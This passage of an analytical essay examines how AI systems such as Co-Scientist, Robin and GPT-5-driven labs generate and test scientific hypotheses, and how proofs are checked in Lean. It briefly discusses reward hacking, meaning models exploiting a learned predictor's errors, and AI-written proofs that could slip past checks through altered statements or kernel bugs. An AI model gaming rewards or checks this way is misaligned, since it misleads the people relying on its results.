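Gottweis and colleagues gave cancer specialists 30 of Co-Scientist's top-ranked suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The specialists chose five drugs, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug. It halved the viability of most of the leukaemia cell lines at about 2 nanomolar, but a much higher concentration was needed to do the same to the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison.

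Binimetinib also shows how little a result in cells can mean for patients. In a mid-stage clinical trial in leukaemia, it had already done little for heavily treated patients whose cancer had a particular mutation. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which is a reasonable response to that trial. But when the researchers later asked for a more detailed clinical analysis, it recommended the drug for frail, heavily treated patients, who sound much more like those in the trial.

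In the next, harder test, Co-Scientist had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and experts picked three. Only one, KIRA6, had much effect. It halved the viability of one leukaemia line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for the non-leukaemia cells, so a dose between the two could harm the cancer and spare other cells. However, two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to halve their viability would have done even more damage to the non-leukaemia cells. Researchers had already tried to attack this leukaemia through the protein that KIRA6 blocks, though not with KIRA6 itself, and Co-Scientist rated its own idea as only moderately novel.

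Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one leukaemia cell line, most of the combinations worked better than the drugs' separate effects would predict. In another, some worked better than predicted and others worse.

Unlike the leukaemia tests, the liver study by Gary Peltz's team compared Co-Scientist's choices with a scientist's (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*). Two of Co-Scientist's three picks worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. The picks were all proteins that affect which genes a cell uses, and the team then found drugs that block each one. They tested the drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells, adding each drug at the same time as a substance that causes scarring.

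All three drugs against one of Co-Scientist's targets reduced scarring, as did vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks a second target. The drug for the third target did not reduce scarring and was toxic. Peltz had good reason to choose one of his own targets, because blocking it had reduced scarring in two mouse models. Either the mice or the organoids are a poor guide to human livers, and only tests in patients could show which.

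| Test | Who chose what to try | Tried | Worked in cells or organoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, drugs from the top 30 | Cancer specialists | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia, drugs without earlier laboratory evidence | Experts | 3 | 1 |
| Liver scarring, Co-Scientist's targets | Experts, from its top-ranked ideas | 3 | 2 |
| Liver scarring, Peltz's targets | Peltz | 2 | 0 |

Altogether, six of Co-Scientist's 11 picks worked. Even if we treat them as a fair sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. We also don't know how well random picks would have done. Many drugs slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish if the dose is high enough. In its main search for cancer treatments, Co-Scientist chose from a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Testing a few random drugs from that list, on the same cells and at the same doses, would have shown how much its choices added.

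The liver result may also not have been very new. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, considered the drugs already well known for reducing scarring. A well-known drug may still be a good choice for treatment, but it is weaker evidence that the system can find something scientists had missed.

### The bacterial result

The best-known test of Co-Scientist used a question that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had already answered in unpublished work, so it involved no new experiment. The team studies pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. These pieces travel in protein shells, and the question was how the same pieces got into so many species. The team had found that the shells attach to tails from various phages (viruses that infect bacteria), and each kind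 of tail gives access to different bacteria.

Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations two days later. The one it ranked first matched the team's finding. According to Google DeepMind, Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had got into his computer, which it had not.

Part of the answer was already in print, though. As *New Scientist* pointed out, the team had published a paper in 2023 about how this family of DNA takes tails from phages, and Co-Scientist had that paper. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. The missing step was realizing that it could use a wider range of tails, and Penadés said all the pieces had been published separately before the system put them together.

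This objection makes the result less mysterious but doesn't fully explain it. Penadés's team also knew their earlier paper, and their assumption about the tails seems to have held them back. A system that hasn't absorbed a field's assumptions may sometimes make a sound connection that specialists resist, but it may also make many that they are right to resist. We can't estimate from one success how often that happens.

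Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the "most of a decade" that Google DeepMind says the team needed is also misleading. The team had to discover that there was something to explain and then prove the explanation with experiments, while Co-Scientist received a well-posed question and returned a list of guesses. Penadés thinks the right guess would have saved his team years. It might have, by sparing them the time they spent on wrong ideas, but they would still have needed the experiments that proved the right one.

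Still, asking a system about unpublished results is a good test, similar to one Thomas Wolf suggested for checking whether models can ask the right questions. Researchers could collect 50 unpublished findings from different laboratories, ask the system for five ranked explanations of each, and count how often it ranked the right one first. That would give a success rate rather than the single success of the Penadés case.

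### Robin's search for a blindness drug

Co-Scientist's tournament ends with a list of ideas. Robin covers more of the discovery loop because it also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose the next experiments, though people still do the physical work.

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave their AI system, Robin, the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin's agents reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and the top-ranked one concerned a layer of cells at the back of the eye that engulfs and clears debris. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make these cells engulf more. After reading about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 drugs and ranked them the same way.

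The researchers tested the top five. One of them, Y-27632, made the cells engulf more. Robin then proposed an experiment to see which genes the drug affected, and found a threefold rise in the activity of a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. It also suggested more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, another eye disease.

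Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) that the project took two and a half months, from the first idea for Robin to the submission of the paper. They say the first round included ten drugs, while the paper lists five. The *Nature* version of the paper, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), adds a second successful drug, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Rodriques and colleagues believe nobody had suggested that mechanism before. An update to their article also reports a test in retinal cells taken directly from human tissue, which are more realistic than a long-established cell line.

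In the original paper, Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold (a rise of 650%), whereas a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase (a rise of 75%). Analysts of this kind of data must decide which measurements come from single, living cells, and that choice can change the result. Robin can run its analysis ten times and look for a consensus, which helps with random variation. But if the model makes the same questionable decision every time, the consensus will be wrong, just as the majority answer in R-Zero can be.

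Robin also depended on people, who chose the disease, wrote the instructions for the data analysis and ran every experiment. Robin proposed feeding the cells fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. The beads show whether the cells engulf more in general, but are a less direct test of whether they would clear the debris that builds up in the disease.

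Robin's idea was only partly new. Its reading included a paper showing that Y-27632 had this effect on the same kind of cell from human donors, so the first hit confirmed a published result. The strategy wasn't new either. *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues, 2020) had already described a screen for drugs that make these cells engulf more. Ripasudil blocks the same family of enzymes as Y-27632, and scientists had suggested such drugs for the other main form of the disease, "wet" macular degeneration. Robin added the proposal to use them, and ripasudil in particular, for the dry form.

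FutureHouse makes fairly modest claims about its hypothesis. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that the team thought the hypothesis would have been very hard to reach without their agents, but did not consider it a "move 37", the move by Google DeepMind's Go program that no expert expected. Andrew White, a project leader, welcomed complaints that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because they showed that people believed it, and said that patients would benefit either way. If the drug works in patients, he is right that its usefulness matters more than the originality of the idea. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of both papers, notes that the treatments either system proposed would still need preclinical and clinical testing.

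### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

None of these tests can separate good ideas from ideas that merely sound good, because researchers tried only the ideas that had impressed them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, avoided this problem by having people carry out dozens of ideas. This was practical because the ideas were for research on language models, where a project takes weeks of programming rather than years in a laboratory.

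The ideas came from an earlier study, in which experts rated proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI's ideas got higher scores, especially for novelty. For the new study, 43 researchers each received one idea at random from a topic they had chosen. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 24 of these ideas, and human experts produced the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but had to keep the central method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results.

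| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's apparent lead disappeared when people tried the ideas. Its ideas had scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up scoring lower on all of them, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. But the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

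A likely reason is that the reviewers could now see experimental results, which they previously had to guess. The way the AI's ideas were selected may also have contributed. The agent generated thousands of ideas for each topic and used a tournament to pick the best, much as Co-Scientist and Robin do. If the judge in such a tournament responds partly to how an idea sounds, it will favour ideas that sound better than they are, and this effect grows with the number of candidates.

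The trial has some weaknesses. People working on AI ideas spent about 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for human ideas, which may have lowered the AI ideas' scores. Of the 66 people who signed up, 23 dropped out, almost all for personal reasons. Outside an experiment, a researcher would also change a method that wasn't working, which might make some of the AI's ideas succeed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and the best model on TasteVal now needs less computing than human experts to reach the same result. But it has that advantage in a setting where it sees how each experiment turns out, whereas the agent in Si and colleagues' study proposed its ideas without any feedback. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that the study never used its results to improve the ideas.

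Si and colleagues found that experts' scores for an idea before anyone tried it were only weakly related to its scores afterwards. The AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated somewhat less exciting afterwards. That suggests caution about the judgment of the specialists who cut Co-Scientist's 30 drugs down to five. They may have removed some of the best suggestions rather than the worst, since nobody tested the other 25.

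### Do the ideas run out?

Generating more hypotheses only helps if the new ones are different. In their original 2024 study, Si and colleagues had their agent write 4,000 short ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were left after they removed the near-duplicates. The share of new ideas in each batch kept falling until the agent was mostly repeating itself.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose a model draws at random from 200 equally likely ideas. The first 400 attempts will turn up about 173 of them, and the next 3,600 can add only the remaining 27, so ten times the computing power yields at most about 16% more ideas. Real models favour some ideas over others, so the common ones appear sooner and the rare ones take longer.

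This is compatible with Gottweis and colleagues' finding that Co-Scientist's ratings kept rising, because the two measure different things. In a standard Elo system, each win takes points from the loser, so the average stays at 1,200 and a high rating only means that a hypothesis is beating the others in its pool. The top ratings can therefore keep rising while the system refines variations on a few ideas. Co-Scientist does have an agent that groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates, which should help. But in Bisht and colleagues' experiment, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about three distinct ones, which suggests that the supply of distinct hypotheses is limited.

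Laboratory results can lead an AI system to new ideas. Robin proposed ripasudil only after results showed that a related drug had worked, and its gene experiment pointed to a possible new drug target that wasn't on its original list. A system that gets laboratory results may therefore keep finding new ideas for longer than one that only reads and debates, but it has to wait for the experiments. Ripasudil was also closely related to the first successful drug, so it didn't open a new line of research.

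Published papers are a poor substitute for this kind of feedback, because they leave out most of what failed. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of negative results as a limitation of Co-Scientist, along with its reliance on open-access papers. Co-Scientist may therefore recommend an experiment that several laboratories have already tried without success. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the papers on both systems call for better access to negative and unpublished results.

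### What case reports leave out

The successes of Co-Scientist and Robin are individual cases. They can show that it is possible for an AI system's hypothesis to hold up in the laboratory, but not how often this happens. Readers will tend to overestimate the rate because they are more likely to hear about successes than failures.

The size of that bias depends on how many teams are trying. Suppose drugs picked at random work on cells one time in five. A team that tests five of them has about a 6% chance of seeing three or more succeed. If 20 teams do this, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them gets such a result, and that team has the most reason to publish. Google has been giving selected research groups access to Co-Scientist, but the number that tested its suggestions and found nothing is not public. Three successes out of five would be weaker evidence if many groups had run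 such tests than if only one had.

Errors that experts catch before an experiment also go unrecorded. Google DeepMind quotes Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, as saying that one made-up claim deep in an output can invalidate all of it. The company adds that catching such errors can take a scientist with deep expertise. Neither system's published results include the hours that specialists spend rejecting bad suggestions, though those hours are part of the work behind each success. If an expert has to read 30 detailed proposals to find five worth testing, some of the time saved on thinking up ideas goes into checking them.

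The robot scientist Adam was much less capable, but its record is easier to interpret. Its designers reported all 20 hypotheses it tested and how many it confirmed, so we know it was right at most 60% of the time, and less often if we count only the conclusions that other evidence supports. A review of AI agents in pancreatic cancer research, *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology*, recommends judging each system by the task it was tested on, not by how broadly its makers describe it. By that standard, Co-Scientist and Robin have shown they can find drugs worth testing on cells when experts help choose among their suggestions.

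We don't yet know whether they do this better or faster than people. Peltz is the only human competitor in any of the drug tests, and he made only two choices. He also co-wrote the study, so he knew which choices were his. FutureHouse did not ask a second team to spend two and a half months looking for drugs for the same disease without Robin. Such a team might have started from Schreiter and colleagues' earlier screen and tested a hundred drugs directly, without needing a ranking.

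A proper comparison would be practical for drugs that scientists can test on cells. Researchers could give a laboratory a system's top-ranked drugs, an equal number chosen by experts and an equal number drawn at random, without revealing which is which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 25%, they would need about 58 drugs in each group. That is far more than were tested for either system, but modest for a laboratory that routinely screens drugs. Ghareeb and colleagues have also published Robin's hypotheses for ten other diseases. Other laboratories could test all of these and report the failures along with the successes.

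## How much faster can experiments run?

A robotic laboratory can test 58 drugs in little more time than it takes to test one, if it has room to run the tests side by side. Robots help much less when each result determines what to try next. The possible speed-up therefore depends on which parts of an experiment take the most time and how many experiments have to wait for earlier ones.

### Where the time goes

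Suppose a team grows cells for two weeks to see how a drug affects them. The figures below are invented, but most laboratory experiments have these parts:

| Part | By hand | Automated | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing samples and instructions | 4 days | 0.5 days | Deliveries, and materials that robots handle badly |
| Waiting for an instrument | 7 days | 1 day | The number of machines and the demand for them |
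| Growing the cells | 14 days | 14 days | Biology |
| Measuring and analysing | 3 days | 0.5 days | The speed of the instrument |
| Total | 28 days | 16 days | |

Automation makes this experiment 1.75 times as fast. If the cells needed only one day to grow, it would be five times as fast.

Running three copies of the experiment at once adds no time, but copies that use cells from the same batch can share the same fault. If a team repeats the experiment with fresh cells after a promising result, it has to wait another 16 days, which doubles the total time.

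Agents can already do some of the preparation. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States that turns a researcher's goal into instructions for a robot, though the system still needs an expert's help. But agents could lengthen the queue for instruments by proposing more experiments, unless laboratories buy more machines. The process being studied is usually the hardest part to shorten. For example, engineers can age a battery faster by heating it, but they then need evidence that heat does the same damage as years of normal use.

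### Experiments that depend on one another

Suppose a team wants to make 20 improvements to an enzyme, and testing each change requires growing a culture for two weeks. If the team needs each result before it can choose the next change, the work takes 40 weeks, no matter how fast the reasoning is.

Robots could test 96 changes in each round, one in each well of a standard plate. If a round yields five helpful changes whose benefits add up, the team can combine them and finish in four rounds, or eight weeks. But changes that help separately sometimes do harm together. The team then can't simply combine them, and the extra wells may let it choose a better change in each round without reducing the number of rounds much.

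Choosing experiments well can reduce how many a team needs. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published results from automated laboratories and found a median sixfold reduction compared with a reference strategy. The reduction tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust.

Running fewer experiments doesn't always take less time, though. A laboratory with enough equipment could run 600 two-week tests at once and finish in two weeks. Choosing and running just 100 tests one at a time would take 200 weeks, or 20 weeks in batches of ten. Careful selection saves the most time when a laboratory can run only a few tests at once.

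### How a laboratory chooses its next experiment

Many automated laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the result of each untested option and how uncertain that prediction is. A formula called an acquisition function then gives each option a score, and the laboratory tries the one with the highest score. One common choice is the expected improvement,

score = average of max(0, *y* − *y*\*),

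where *y* is the possible result and *y*\* is the best result so far.

Suppose the best mixture so far yields 50%. The model predicts that mixture A is equally likely to yield 51% or 53%, and that mixture B is equally likely to yield 25% or 65%. A has the higher average yield, 52% against 45%. But A's expected improvement is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 points, while B's is (0 + 15)/2 = 7.5 points, so the laboratory tries B. If B yields only 25%, the laboratory still has its 50% mixture, and the result improves the model's predictions for similar mixtures.

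*AIMBio-Mat* (2026) proposes a platform that selects only from permitted, safe options and lets a person override its recommendation, so the highest-scoring option isn't always chosen.

A laboratory searching for the best yield may never run the test that explains why a mixture works. To learn which explanation is right, it needs to score tests by their expected information gain instead. Suppose four explanations are equally likely. A test that splits them two against two always eliminates half of them, gaining one bit of information. A test that separates one explanation from the other three leaves three possibilities three times in four, and its average gain is only 0.81 bits. Xu, Wang and colleagues stress in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) that the rule for selecting tests has to suit the decision the scientists want to make.

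### Berkeley's A-Lab

The best-known automated materials laboratory is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it makes compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the one predicted for the target compound. If less than half of the product is the target, the laboratory tries another recipe.

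The laboratory chooses later recipes using chemistry as well as past results. Powders tend to react two at a time, and a reaction can get stuck at an intermediate compound that has little energy left to release. For one target, the first recipe led to intermediates with only 8 units of energy left. The laboratory switched to a route that left 77 units, and the yield rose by about 70%. It also skipped recipes that would lead to intermediates it had already seen, which could rule out up to 80% of the options. This approach improved the yield for nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to make at all. But 30 of the 36 successes that the paper now reports came from recipes based on published syntheses of similar materials.

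The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the lab now works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. That figure probably reflects how many experiments the lab can run rather than how quickly each one finishes, because each sample in the original study still spent four hours at full heat. The robots also get stuck, and if a rack jams overnight, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely.

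The original paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Chemistry World reported on a critique that concluded the lab had discovered no new materials. One problem was the X-ray analysis, because a mixture of two known materials can produce a pattern that looks like that of a new one, as the science magazine Helix explains. VentureBeat quoted a response to one of the critics in which Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the lab, defended the work but conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better.

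A correction in January 2026 reduced the count to 36 successes out of 57, with four more inconclusive. The paper now calls the targets "new to the lab", meaning they were absent from the data used to train its recipe software. That is a much weaker claim than discovering a material nobody had made. The A-Lab did show that robots can carry out and revise difficult syntheses with little help, but correcting the account of its 17 days of experiments took more than two years. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a later review, still gives the original figures.

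### OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein experiments

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment with faster feedback. They wanted to make proteins more cheaply using extract from broken-up cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston made them and measured how much fluorescent protein each one produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

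Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that they tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 a gram.

Most incubations took 20 hours, although some took up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. If all the plates in each round had incubated together, six rounds would have needed five days of incubation, less than 3% of the project. The rest of the time went to other work. The first round alone filled 146 plates, and people also changed solutions that the robots were dispensing inaccurately, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the cell extract and DNA. Unlike the two-week culture, this project could go many times faster with better automation.

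The 40% saving is harder to attribute to GPT-5. The best mixture cost about 23% less per litre than the published recipe and produced 27% more protein. Most of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, which make up over 90% of the published recipe's cost. Ginkgo's protocol fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 didn't choose them, though it did find mixtures that worked well with these smaller amounts. Smith and colleagues also compared their yield with the published figure, which came from a different batch of extract, so some of the extra protein may come from the improved extract and DNA.

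OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says its result covers one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues used one of their best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in amounts visible in a standard test. A scientist using the same robots and budget would be a useful comparison. The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest* reports that Ginkgo's chief executive has spent months planning a contest between a top scientist and OpenAI's models.

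### Costs and fields

Automated laboratories now work in several fields, and their costs vary widely. Most of these figures come from Scientific American. The A-Lab's cost and capacity come from Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, and the solar cell figure comes from the review of self-driving laboratories.

| Laboratory | Field | Cost | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
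| A-Lab | Inorganic materials | $2 million | Up to 200 samples a day |
| Innovative Genomics Institute | Gut microbes from cattle | $1 million | Not given |
| Ginkgo's system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Biology | $47 million | Not given |
| Recursion | Images of cells for drug discovery | Not given | Up to 2.2 million experiments a week |
| AMANDA | Thin-film solar cells | Not given | 216 devices a workday |

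The start-up Lila Sciences says it used AI and robots to develop an experimental cancer therapy for about 1% of what the leading competing effort cost, but nobody has independently confirmed this. Independent evidence is scarce in general. *Autonomous Research Agents* found nine systems that closed the whole discovery loop, but only one, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, had been externally validated by physical experiments.

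Researchers also tend to demonstrate these systems on problems with quick tests. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) explains that its agents were set to designing short pieces of DNA that bind to chosen targets, partly because the tests were fast enough for several rounds. When the DNA began sticking to the wrong targets, the agents worked out why and switched to different structures. Impressive successes like this one and Ginkgo's are weak evidence of how fast the same methods would work on slow-growing cells or crops that need a whole season.

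### Can simulation replace measurement?

Simulations can eliminate the wait for laboratory results if they are accurate enough. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to millions of calculations on crystals and asked it for an untried solar cell material. In 4 minutes and 20 seconds, it chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus and planned how to make it. Testing a plan like this in a laboratory often takes weeks, so a faster agent would save almost no time.

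The calculations are weakest at predicting whether a compound is stable. Chemists judge stability by comparing the compound's energy with that of the substances it could break down into. Standard calculations of these energies are typically off by tens of millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, about as large as the margin by which most compounds are stable. If the errors are random with a standard deviation of 30 meV per atom, a compound that appears stable by 10 meV per atom has a 37% chance of being unstable. Errors for similar compounds partly cancel out, so the real chance of instability is often lower.

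The A-Lab ran into this problem when all its attempts at one target produced a different compound, lanthanum manganese oxide, which was highly unstable according to the calculations even though chemists make it regularly. Across the 57 targets, calculated stability had no clear link to whether the laboratory could make each one.

Knowing that a substance is stable also isn't enough for a chemist to make it. Pires and colleagues calculated 17.4 billion possible reactions and ranked them by the energy they release. The ranking did worse than chance at picking out the ingredients chemists use, because it favoured highly reactive substances that nobody handles in air. They therefore use the calculations to generate options and the language model for practical questions, such as whether an ingredient is safe to handle.

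Simulation is still useful as a filter. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates work, and a simulation accepts 80% of those and 10% of the rest. That leaves 1,070 candidates, of which 80 work. The laboratory needs about 13 tests for each success instead of 100, but more than 90% of its tests still fail, and the filter has thrown out 20 candidates that would have worked.

Protein design has had similar success rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests of small proteins designed to stick to five targets. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) stuck to their targets. This is an achievement for a general-purpose model, although specialist software still handled some key steps. Researchers had to measure all 322 designs to find those 35, and sticking to a target is only the first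 thing a protein drug has to do.

### Clinical trials

Trials in patients are the hardest experiments to speed up. The trade association BIO and its partners studied trials from 2011 to 2020 and reported how long each stage took on average and what share of drugs moved on to the next. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many drugs discovered with AI had succeeded in the first two stages.

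| Stage | Average length | All drugs that moved on | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: mainly safety | 2.3 years | 52% | 21 of 24 |
| Phase 2: early evidence of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% | 4 of 10 |
| Phase 3: large trials | 3.3 years | 58% | No data |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | No data |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 8% | No data |

The phase 1 result suggests that AI helps companies choose safer drugs, or drugs that behave more predictably in the body. The phase 2 result is very weak evidence, because with only ten drugs the true success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If both rates held up and the later stages stayed the same, about 18% of drugs entering trials would be approved instead of 8%. Companies would need to start trials of five or six drugs for each approval instead of about 13. That would save a lot of money, but each successful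 drug would still take as long to test.

Rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, shows where AI saves time. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule, and had a candidate ready for safety studies in about 18 months. More than four years later, it published the results of a 12-week phase 2 trial with 71 patients.

Trials can take far less than ten years, though. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine went from its first volunteer to emergency authorisation in less than eight months. This was possible because the companies overlapped the trial phases, governments made the vaccine a priority, and infections were so common that results came quickly. AI could also help with recruitment. Tomašev and colleagues describe tools that search health records for suitable patients.

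Enrolling more patients can also shorten a trial. Suppose a trial has to record 170 heart attacks, and 1% of participants have one each year. It could follow 4,250 people for four years or 17,000 people for one. But if the drug takes three years to have an effect, the larger trial would finish too soon to detect it. Research ethics also allows researchers to assign patients to treatments at random only if experts are unsure which treatment is better, so they can't run trials as freely as software companies test new features.

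### Laboratory results as training signals

Experiments could also provide an outside check on AI systems during training. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts the nearly free checks available in mathematics with biomedical feedback, which is "sparse, delayed, and noisy". Each of these three properties makes training harder.

Reinforcement learning needs many small updates, each based on the model's latest attempts. If a program can score the attempts in one minute, 1,000 updates take about 17 hours of scoring. If scoring requires a 20-hour incubation, the same 1,000 updates take about 2.3 years. More robots could score more attempts per update, but each update would still have to wait 20 hours for its scores.

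Noise greatly increases the number of tests needed. Early in the Ginkgo project, the yields of identical mixtures on the same plate varied by more than 40%, and changes to the process reduced this to a median of 17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement in yield, a laboratory would need about 45 copies of each mixture with 17% variation and about 250 with 40%. Smith and colleagues ran four copies of most mixtures, which was enough to find large improvements but too few to reward small ones reliably.

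A failed experiment is also ambiguous because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a single reward can't distinguish a badly chosen experiment from a badly performed one. Slow reactions held back 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make. When people ground up the samples again and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. A model trained on the original results would have learned to avoid two compounds that the laboratory could make.

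One alternative is to train a second model to predict laboratory results and use its predictions as rewards. Smith and colleagues think their almost 150,000 measurements are enough for reinforcement learning. That may be true for mixtures like the ones they tested, but a model in training would tend to exploit the predictor's errors, as agents do with simulators. Ding therefore recommends using new measurements to correct the predictor as the search continues. A language model's opinion is no substitute for those measurements. In the first three rounds at Ginkgo, a model playing a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs, but the best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores.

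A model can also use experimental results without training, by reading them before it plans the next round. GPT-5 needed only six rounds when it worked this way, far fewer than reinforcement learning would normally take. But because the model's weights don't change, what it learns stays in the notes and data for one project.

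## Can checking and replication keep up?

Scientists can't rely on a result until someone has checked it, and AI systems now produce results faster than people can check them by hand. How much this matters depends on the kind of check. In mathematics, a computer can do most of the checking, so it has kept up well. In other sciences, checking may mean rerunning an analysis, repeating an experiment or asking an expert to read a paper.

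### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check against the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to take a lot of effort. People spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code.

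Lean is the proof checker most mathematicians use. It relies on a small trusted program called the kernel to check proofs, so nobody needs to trust their source (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). A confused or dishonest model therefore can't get a wrong step accepted unless the kernel has a bug.

That still leaves several ways to go wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard starts a list of four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof:

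1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as people understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement, with no altered definitions or extra assumptions?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but the question about the statement needs people. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would state a case that Fermat could prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

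Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since most mistakes would have made the theorem false.

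Kernel bugs are a smaller worry. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner has not seen an agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers. There are now 36, and Breitner built one that is formally proven correct. Using several checkers helps because different people wrote them, so they are unlikely to share a bug.

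### A proof that nobody has read

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, tested these checks in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper.

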